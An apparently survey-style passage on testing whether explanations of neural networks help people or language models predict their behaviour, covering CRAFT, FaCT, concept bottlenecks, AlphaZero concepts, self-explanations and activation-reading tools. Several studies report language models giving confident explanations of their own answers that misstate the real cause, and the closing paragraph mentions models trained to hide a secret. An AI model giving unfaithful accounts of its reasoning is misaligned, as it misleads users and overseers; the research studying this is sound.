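2. Find two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and whose product UWᵀ comes as close as possible to A. Each column of W is a pattern of activations, which serves as a concept. Each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop.
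3. Score how much each concept matters to the output.
4. Map each concept back onto the original picture.

Suppose a crop has the activations (2, 4, 3), and W contains the concepts (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The crop is then 2 units of the first concept plus 3 of the second. Because no values are negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. In practice the match is only approximate, since W holds far fewer concepts than there are activations.

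One concept can still combine several ideas, especially near the output, where the network has merged much of what it detected earlier. If a concept's crops look unrelated, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorization on them in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

To score each concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times and records how much the output varies. A concept's score, called its total Sobol index, is the output's average variance when all the other concepts stay fixed, divided by its total variance. If a picture has one unit each of snow and fur, and the output is 2 × snow + fur, snow gets 0.8 and fur gets 0.2.

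These scores have no sign. If the output were 2 × snow − fur, the scores would be the same, although fur would now count against the category. A reader has to learn the direction of the effect from another source, such as examples.

The last step, locating each concept in the image, requires the gradient of the concept's amount with respect to the pixels. The amounts come from solving an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Fel and colleagues derive the gradients from the conditions that any solution must satisfy. Attribution methods such as Grad-CAM can then map each concept separately.

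Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks regions of the picture without explaining the mistake. Their concept-based method, CRAFT, produced maps for two concepts, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people in ski pants often appear in them clearing snow. It is therefore plausible that the network chose "shovel" because it treated the ground as dirt and the suit as ski pants. Editing the ground or the suit and running the network again would test this explanation.

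### Whether concepts help people predict a classifier

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with the prediction protocol that Colin and colleagues had used for attribution maps. They also tested ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups segments with similar activations. One CRAFT group saw only the general concepts for each category, while another also saw maps of where the concepts appeared in each training image.

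The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds. The best map was Grad-CAM for the first task, SmoothGrad for the leaves, and the plain gradient for the foxes.

| Shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best attribution map | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
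| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

On huskies and wolves, people with full CRAFT made about 86% fewer errors than people without explanations, compared with 54% fewer for Grad-CAM. People with CRAFT got 90.6% right in the first round, so they found the background bias almost at once. On the leaves, CRAFT was only about one percentage point ahead of SmoothGrad.

Concepts also failed on the foxes, the ImageNet task where every map had failed. People who saw CRAFT's concepts and maps did worse than people who saw no explanation, and their accuracy fell from 56.5% in the first round to 49.4% in the third. CRAFT's Utility, the ratio Colin and colleagues used, was 1.53 on huskies and wolves, 1.15 on the leaves and 0.87 on the foxes. Fel and colleagues concluded that no method had yet beaten the no-explanation group on the fox task.

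The similarity that may have made the maps fail could also explain the failure here if CRAFT returns crops of fox faces for both categories, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

The scores for the maps and for the no-explanation group are identical to those in Colin and colleagues' study, so Fel and colleagues appear to have compared new participants with people from the earlier experiment. Differences between the two sets of people could have shifted the results by a few points, which is unlikely to explain the 33-point lead on huskies and wolves but could easily account for CRAFT's narrow lead over SmoothGrad on the leaves.

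Sixt and colleagues got a very different result with two species of block-shaped animals they invented. Their concepts also came from factorizing activations, and each was shown as a row of five pictures with the matching region highlighted. The 59 people who saw these rows were right about which attributes mattered to the model only about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80.8% for the group that saw sorted images.

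A score so far below chance means the explanations led people to wrong answers. About 81% of the group called the background relevant, although the model hardly used it. More than half called the legs' position irrelevant, but changing it reversed the model's answer in 42% of cases, compared with 7% for changing the colour.

The participants' comments suggest why. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One participant expected only the legs and the nearest blocks to be highlighted, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". A highlight over the body cannot distinguish between the animal's colour, shape and posture, so these concept explanations had the same weakness as attribution maps.

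Snow and huskies are in different parts of the picture, which may be why concepts worked so much better there. The two studies also differ in other ways. Sixt and colleagues' network could have negative activations, so they had to drop the rule against negative numbers. They showed the five concepts most closely related to the model's output, and even these had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with it. Their result is therefore strong evidence against these particular explanations, but weaker evidence against concepts in general.

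The counterfactual images also brought no significant overall gain. They changed the background by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the legs, but 12 of the 21 participants who noticed the background change concluded that it mattered.

### Recognising a concept and deciding with it

In later studies, researchers have mostly asked people whether a concept is clear or measured the decisions people make with it. Neither method establishes that people can predict the model's behavior.

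Fel and colleagues also tested how clear the concepts were, alongside their prediction test. They showed people five crops from one category, four of which shared a concept, and asked which was the odd one out. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, when guessing would give 20%. With sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the improvement for laypeople was statistically significant. People could see what most groups of crops had in common, but this doesn't mean they knew how the network used those shared features.

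Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested recognition in a similar way in *ConEx*. ConEx first has the language model GPT-4o list visual attributes for each category, such as "yellow beak". An image-segmentation program then looks for each attribute in the pictures. ConEx uses the resulting segments to compute a direction in the network's activations, much as TCAV does, and draws a map for each concept.

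In the test, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same category. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with another automatic method, MCD. All three methods beat guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. But a person can match a highlighted beak to other pictures of beaks without knowing what the network would do if the beak were a different colour.

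*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is an image classifier that uses concepts in its own computation. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activations with a combination of concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations using only a few patterns at a time. The rest of the classifier uses only that combination. FaCT also uses a type of layer whose output can be split exactly among its inputs, so the concepts' contributions add up to the category's score. These changes lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points.

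Thirty-eight volunteers looked at the ten pictures that most activated a concept and rated how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. They found FaCT's concepts much clearer than individual channels, the separate grids of activations in a comparable network without the autoencoder. Maps of where the concept appeared helped with early layers, where concepts tend to be simple patterns such as curves, and raised ratings by about half a point on average. The researchers illustrate this benefit with concepts that scored 2.5 or lower without maps, but some of those scores were probably low by chance and would have risen with a second group of raters even without maps.

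These ratings don't show that FaCT helps people predict its output, since Hase and Bansal found no evidence of a link between ratings and predictions. FaCT also has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts per layer. Only a few are active in any one patch of a picture, but a picture has many patches, and people struggled to use even 32 concepts.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied decisions using concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a set of named concepts and then compute the answer from those estimates alone. A person can therefore run a counterfactual test on the model by moving a slider to change a concept and immediately seeing whether the answer changes.

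In the first study, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten skin conditions with the help of a model that was right about seven of the ten. Seven participants used the sliders and made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Those who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small group.

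In the second study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from one of two models. One recommended the right move in 98.9% of its test cases and the other in 81.3%. Some players saw only the recommended move, while others also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total value of their cards. The concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. The combined improvement was significant (p = 0.042), but only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that concepts cannot do harm. Using the sliders did not significantly improve the results further.

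Players agreed with the model more often when they used the sliders (86.7% compared with 77.1%). This doesn't prove that the sliders created trust, because players chose when to use them, and only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them.

The sliders also revealed a mismatch between people's reasoning and the models'. In the original work on concept bottleneck models, automatically replacing wrong concept estimates with the true values improved the models' answers. In Furby and colleagues' studies, people's corrections often made the concept estimates more accurate too, but mostly didn't improve the models' answers, except with the weaker Blackjack model. People seem to have corrected the concepts that mattered to them, which often weren't the ones the models' answers depended on.

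### Wrong names and missing concepts

A reader sees a concept as a word or a set of pictures, and either can misrepresent the pattern inside the network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an existing program to automatically name six of FaCT's concepts from their analysis of a basketball photograph that FaCT mistook for volleyball. Four of the names fitted well: "balls", "jerseys", "volleyball" and "basketball". But the program gave the name "flexible" to a concept that the researchers describe as limbs, and "rugby" to one that they describe as a person with a shirt.

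The researchers present this as evidence that automatic naming works well, and most of the names support that claim, but the other two would mislead someone trying to predict the model's behavior. A reader who learns that "rugby" contributed to the score for volleyball might expect a photograph of a rugby ball to raise that score, when the pattern is about people in shirts.

TCAV's user starts by naming a concept and can wrongly assume that the direction matches the name. The direction captures whatever separates the example pictures from the random ones. Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were all pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear suits. Similarly, if most of the example photographs for "snow" also contained pine trees, a high score for "snow" could partly reflect the trees. The check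 against random photographs wouldn't catch this, because the direction would still be stable.

An explanation can also omit a concept. TCAV covers only the concepts that someone tests. In Furby and colleagues' skin study, the data came with 48 clinical concepts, but the model used only the 22 that occurred at least 50 times, so a doctor who thought a rarer sign was decisive had no slider for it.

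ConEx builds its list of concepts automatically, then keeps only those that appear in at least 15% of a category's pictures and help to cover the object itself. If a classifier labels every animal in snow "wolf", the second condition could remove snow, the one concept that matters, because it lies outside the animal. Elisha and colleagues regard a focus on meaningful parts as an advantage because it keeps incidental backgrounds out of the explanation, but an accurate explanation has to include the background if the classifier relies on it.

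### Concepts that do not add up to the output

Even a well-named and complete list of concepts can misrepresent how the network reaches its answer. Researchers often check for this with a deletion test that removes concepts instead of pixels. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), argue that this test has the same problems as deleting pixels, including the choice of replacement and the unfamiliar activations that result.

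Other checks test whether the model's output can be reproduced from the concepts, but they use calculations no reader could carry out. One trains an extra network with a million parameters to turn the concepts back into activations. If that network does the difficult part of the computation, a good result is little evidence of what a person could learn from the explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), which allows only the simplest calculation. To get the score for a category, it multiplies the amount of each concept in the picture by that concept's importance and adds the results. It converts the scores for all categories into probabilities and compares them with the model's:

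error = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for category i, and p̂ᵢ is the probability computed from the explanation. The error is 0 if the two sets of probabilities agree completely and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the model gives "wolf" 0.92, "husky" 0.07 and everything else 0.01, while the explanation implies 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The differences are 0.32, 0.28 and 0.04, so the error is 0.32.

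Kumar and Ahuja first tested the measure on explanations whose quality they knew. The model's own final weights, treated as concepts, are a perfect explanation, and their error was 0. The error was 0.862 with the right concepts but random importances, and 0.883 with everything random. Two older measures failed this check. One still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, and a version of the other ranked the fully random explanation above the perfect one.

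They then tested seven methods that find concepts automatically, using a classifier for 101 kinds of object and five concepts per category. The table shows three of the methods and the random explanation:

| Explanation | SURF error | Same top category as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Random | 0.883 | 1.3% |

The sparse autoencoder did best of the seven, but its error was still considerable. CRAFT's error was almost as large as a random explanation's. Yet adding up CRAFT's concepts gave the same top category as the model for nine in ten pictures, which a random explanation almost never did.

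Both results can be true if CRAFT's concepts put the right category first by only a small margin. The implied probabilities would then be spread almost evenly over the 101 categories, unlike the model's confident answer. Someone could use such an explanation to predict the label, but it would give them a poor idea of how confident the model is or which category comes second.

The measure also puts CRAFT at a disadvantage because it uses the importance scores as weights in a sum. CRAFT's scores are Sobol indices, which have no sign and were never meant to be used as such weights. Kumar and Ahuja would answer that readers are likely to combine amounts and importances in roughly this way, so the explanation should still work when they do. Part of the problem is that CRAFT and several other methods look for each category's concepts only in pictures of that category, so the concepts for "wolf"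 may describe a picture of a chair very badly. Finding more concepts didn't reliably help CRAFT.

SURF covers only the last layer of a network, and it doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts. MCD had less than half of CRAFT's error, but in Elisha and colleagues' test people matched its concepts correctly only about a third of the time. FaCT avoids the kind of error MCD and CRAFT have because its concepts are part of the calculation, but it can explain only its own predictions, so someone with an existing classifier would have to replace it.

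### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

People already have the concepts discussed so far, such as snow or a beak. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people may lack. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed human players.

One method searches AlphaZero's activations for directions that correspond to plans, meaning sequences of moves with a purpose. It keeps only the directions that pass two tests. First, positions that illustrate the direction must help another AI system that doesn't know the concept choose the same moves as AlphaZero. Second, the direction must contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. The resulting concepts have no names, so the researchers taught each one through chess positions that exemplify it.

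Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases:

1. They chose a move in four positions per concept.
2. They saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and the main continuations it had calculated.
3. They chose a move in four new positions per concept, without help.

A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. The study is therefore close to a forward simulation test, although the grandmasters were presumably looking for the best move rather than trying to imitate the program.

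| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct moves out of 52. Their comments suggest that some of the ideas were new to them. In one position, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn sheltering its own king, because opening that side of the board favoured its pieces. One grandmaster called the idea "not natural". The same player found none of AlphaZero's four moves for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

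The players did not always learn the concepts. On a concept that involved giving up material for space, one player found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the final phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. The scores may therefore understate what the players learned.

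The study is too small to show how well such teaching works. The four grandmasters improved by five, three, two and one positions, with each position worth 6 to 8 percentage points. The positions before and after the lesson were different, so the second set may have been easier for some players. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, so the grandmasters might have learned something general about its style, such as a willingness to ignore material, rather than the particular concepts.

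These readers were also exceptional, because decades of chess experience let a grandmaster see what four positions have in common. The people who looked at foxes had no such background, and CRAFT's pictures did not help them.

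## Explanations in words, and language models as test readers

AlphaZero cannot put its concepts into words, so the grandmasters had to infer them from examples. A language model can explain its answers in sentences that people can follow, but those explanations may be false.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write a short story about two shows from a list of 14. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and mentioned in its reasoning before the story that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

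A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and a post-hoc explanation is one that it writes afterwards. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe both as highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because a model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to a record of how it reached the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

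A self-explanation might still help people predict the model. Researchers can test this with follow-up questions.

### Generality and precision

GPT-4 answered "yes" to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer.

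Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used cases like this to score explanations in four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write follow-up questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People work out which answer the explanation implies for each follow-up, and set aside those it doesn't settle.
4. The researchers put the remaining follow-ups to the model.

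Precision is the share of these follow-ups that the model answers as the explanation implies. Generality is how varied the follow-ups are, measured as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them.

Suppose GPT-4's explanation settles three follow-ups:

- "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" (implied answer: yes)
- "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" (yes)
- "Do most restaurants in Rabat serve ham?" (no)

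If GPT-4 answers only the last two as expected, precision is 2/3. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. One of the paper's measures of similarity divides the number of words two questions share by the total number of distinct words in the two, ignoring common words such as "is" and "in". The first two questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. The third shares no words with either. The average over the three pairs is 0.17, so generality is 0.83.

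People don't always agree on whether an explanation lets them predict a model's answer to a new question. One model gave the average lifespans of monkeys and humans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some readers thought this was enough to predict the model's answer on whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

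Precision averaged 79.8% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions like the one about Casablanca. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can at least detect very bad explanations.

Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.01 to 0.02). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at nearly 0.4, so noise in the ratings does not explain the result. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them better guides to the model's behavior.

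However, Chen and colleagues didn't test predictions made without explanations. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered "yes" about the BLT might have made many of the same predictions, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations added.

### Four tests with a comparison

Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanations help predict its answers, using 18 models released in 2025. They turned each row of seven datasets, most of them tables, into a short description, for example of a patient who may have heart disease. A model classified the patient and explained its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then tried to predict how the first model would classify a second patient who differed in one or two features. It did this once without the explanation and once with it.

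Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, depending on the model that wrote them, and removed 11.0% to 36.5% of the predictors' errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For example, a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have removed only 77.8% of the errors, compared with the 35.6% that Qwen3-32B's explanations removed.

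The benefit was largest for diabetes, where explanations removed 42.8% of errors, and smallest for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people, where they removed 6.0%. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

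Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit in a different setting. They ran models 30 times on each of a set of real users' prompts, and had another model look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompt to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function in a short piece of code as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the mistake to one run in 30.

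The researchers asked each model to explain its behaviour. They gave the explanation to a predictor, along with the original conversation and a proposed edit, and the predictor judged whether the edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not make any of the five predictors more accurate.

The researchers then trained both models on reports of what had really caused their behaviour. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and the strong predictors already predicted well from the conversation alone.

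A separate test suggests that the smaller model had learned to write explanations that sounded good but didn't reliably identify what had caused its answers. Users described a moral conflict and added their own opinion of who was in the wrong. The trained Qwen3-8B named that opinion as the cause of its verdict 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the verdict, and 82% of the time when the opinion agreed with the verdict the model would have given anyway. The larger model distinguished the two cases to some extent, naming the opinion 61% and 31% of the time, respectively.

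*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers altered each passage piece by piece and scored each part by how the answer changed. They then put the highest-scoring part into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

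| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

Quoting the most important sentence helped more than the model's own post-hoc explanation. Most of the benefit disappeared when a language model rewrote the attribution more fluently. Single words barely helped, much as a highlighted patch of pixels can be too small to show what mattered.

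In their study with 28 volunteers, Hong and Roth also had language models predict GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by only 2 points. When language models made the predictions, explanations from GPT-4 and two other models raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one.

### Why the results differ

The table sets these designs side by side.

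| Study | What the model did | What the reader predicted | Reader | Effect of self-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Classified short descriptions | Its answer after one or two features changed | Five language models | 11.0% to 36.5% of errors removed |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Behaved unexpectedly in a conversation | Whether an edit would change the behaviour | Five language models | No improvement without training |
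| Hong and Roth, passages | Answered from a text | Its answer to another question on the same text | GPT-5-mini | Gain of 2.8 to 24.0 points |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Answered yes-or-no questions | Its answer to a related question | Two language models | Average gains of about 15 and 31 points |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Answered yes-or-no questions | Its answer to a related question | 28 people | Gain of 2 points |

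Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A table of patients lists the same few features for each one, so a criterion that the model gives for one patient usually applies to the next. But an explanation of why a model misread a piece of code has to identify one cause among everything in a long conversation.

The choice of cases probably matters too. Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, which is where a model's ordinary account of itself is most likely to fail. Their predictors also saw the whole conversation, including the model's response, so an explanation had less to add.

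Mayne and colleagues point out a further difficulty with questions about general knowledge. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't include that, so it can be completely faithful and still not help. Pairs of patients avoid this problem because the description contains everything that changes.

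When the questions are about a passage, the explanation can nearly give away the answer. In one example, a chain of thought noted that the text didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question asked when that office was founded. The predictor guessed 1890 without the explanation, but with it correctly expected the model to give no answer.

These differences could explain the disagreement, but no study has changed one of them while keeping the rest the same.

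### Whether the model knows something about itself

An explanation may help because it describes how any competent model would treat the case, not because the model has access to how it reached its own answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Errors removed by its own explanations | Errors removed by other models' explanations |
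|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations were better than those written by other models. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. But explanations from other models gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it did not depend on such knowledge.

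The passages gave a similar result. A chain of thought from Llama-3-8B raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models' answers.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of special self-knowledge when they trained models to predict the effect of an edit directly, with a "yes" or a "no". Training greatly improved the models' predictions, to about the level that Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, reached by reading the same conversations. But when two small models were each trained on data about both, each learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself.

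### Three kinds of automated reader

Most of these experiments used language models in place of human readers. Other researchers have built such stand-ins in different ways, and some have compared them with people.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed SimEvals, which train a small model for each kind of explanation. The small model learns from the information a study participant would see, along with the right answers for a set of examples. Its accuracy on new examples shows how much useful information the explanation contains.

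They compared these small models with people on two tasks, with 20 people for each kind of explanation. One task was to judge whether raising a certain feature would raise a model's output. The other was to judge whether a model's training data contained a particular error, in which an average age had replaced some people's real ages.

| Task | Shown | Small model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
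| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was clearly better for one task and SHAP for the other, for both the small models and people. SHAP's weaker result on the first task is unsurprising, because its scores can be negative even when raising the feature raises the output.

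The small models were far more accurate than people, though. LIME's explanations contained nearly everything needed to answer the first question, but people who saw them still got about three in ten answers wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to include in a study with people, not to replace the study. If even a trained model can't find the answer in an explanation, there is little reason to expect that people will.

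They also compared a small model with the people in Hase and Bansal's forward test. LIME ranked first for both, but the small model saw an explanation of every test case, while Hase and Bansal hid these explanations from people. The small model's accuracy of almost 100% may therefore partly reflect answers leaked by the explanations.

In 2022, Pruthi and colleagues proposed a test that avoids this problem by using explanations only in training. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model, either from the teacher's answers alone or from its answers and explanations. If the explanations are useful, a student trained with them should imitate the teacher better on new questions than one trained without them.

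When Hong and Roth applied this test to their passages, only chains of thought consistently improved the student. Attributions that had helped GPT-5-mini often did not help the student. An explanation can therefore help a reader who is looking at it without teaching them anything they can apply to later cases. But updating a network's weights is so unlike studying examples that a failure to teach the student is weak evidence about whether people would learn.

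ConSim, introduced in 2025, comes closest to the experiments with people. A language model reads a description of a classification task, a set of texts with the classifier's labels, and concept-based explanations. It then predicts the classifier's labels for new texts that come without explanations. Because this requires no training and no participants, researchers can compare many explanation methods on many datasets.

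### Readers that skip the explanation

In September 2026, two of ConSim's developers and other researchers re-examined the method. Their paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, reproduced ConSim's broad ranking of explanation methods but found that the explanations had little effect on the predictions.

As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier misclassified half of the texts, so always giving the correct label would score only 50%. Yet on several datasets, language models scored above 70% when they saw only the task description and category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Matching its correct answers could earn them at most 50 points, so they must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes. They were apparently solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes.

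The content of the explanations often made no difference to the scores. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another method's concept for "dentist" was made up of words that counted against that category, such as "Ph.D." and "Professor". Both methods scored 71.2%. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

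People take the same shortcut when they recognise a husky and assume the classifier does too. ConSim tries to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so the reader has to use the examples and explanations to learn what each label stands for.

The replication showed that this creates another shortcut. It included an invented explanation method whose only concepts were the category names. The method "explained" the label "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon", which reveals what the label means but not how the classifier recognises surgeons. It beat every real method. Hiding the names in the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, because a word like "scalpel" would also give the category away.

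Explanations helped most when the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and the reader could not simply solve the task alone. The paper therefore recommends difficult or unfamiliar tasks, more cases where the classifier is wrong, and a comparison with an explanation that only leaks the category. The language models it used were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not write out their reasoning, so stronger ones might use explanations better. One of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without.

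Mayne and colleagues' design is less open to these problems because they compared each prediction with one that the same reader made without the explanation. Skill at the task alone therefore could not produce a gain. But the results with borrowed explanations show that a gain can come largely from information about the task.

### What a model's score says about people

Whether a language model can stand in for a person depends on the task. In the Casablanca study, readers only had to decide what an explanation implied. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.49, and people agreed with one another at 0.50. On a second task, judging which of two replies to an online post people would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person on both tasks, although people agreed little with one another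 on the second.

In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, however, the language model's yes-or-no predictions of what a model would do matched people's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. That is not far above the 50% expected if both guessed at random.

Human and automated readers also responded differently to explanations. On follow-up questions written by language models, when GPT-4's first answer had been wrong, explanations made the automated readers 20 to 30 points less likely to predict that GPT-4 would repeat it. People's overall accuracy on the same kind of question changed little, by between −2 and +1 points.

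Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the language models could decline to guess and people could not. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of question, which is worse than guessing at random. Explanations may have raised its score partly by getting it to answer more often.

A gain for an automated reader therefore shows that at least one reader can use information in the explanation, but not that people can find that information, remember it and apply it to a new case. A lack of gain is also ambiguous, because the reader may have already known the answer.

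### Translating internal activity into text

Another way to explain a model in words is to read its activations instead of asking it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that do this:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at one point in a text.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the patterns that are active at one point in a text, each with a short label in words.

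Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, as in the tests of self-explanations. It could use one of the tools up to five times before answering. None of the tools made it more accurate than it was from reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. It was also the same after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

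The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never linked the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in 0.6% of cases. A reader could learn from it that the model was representing "max" and "min", but not that these names caused the mistake.

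The same kinds of tools have worked well on models that researchers trained to hide something. For instance, if a model has a secret word, the tool may reveal a concept that stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has.

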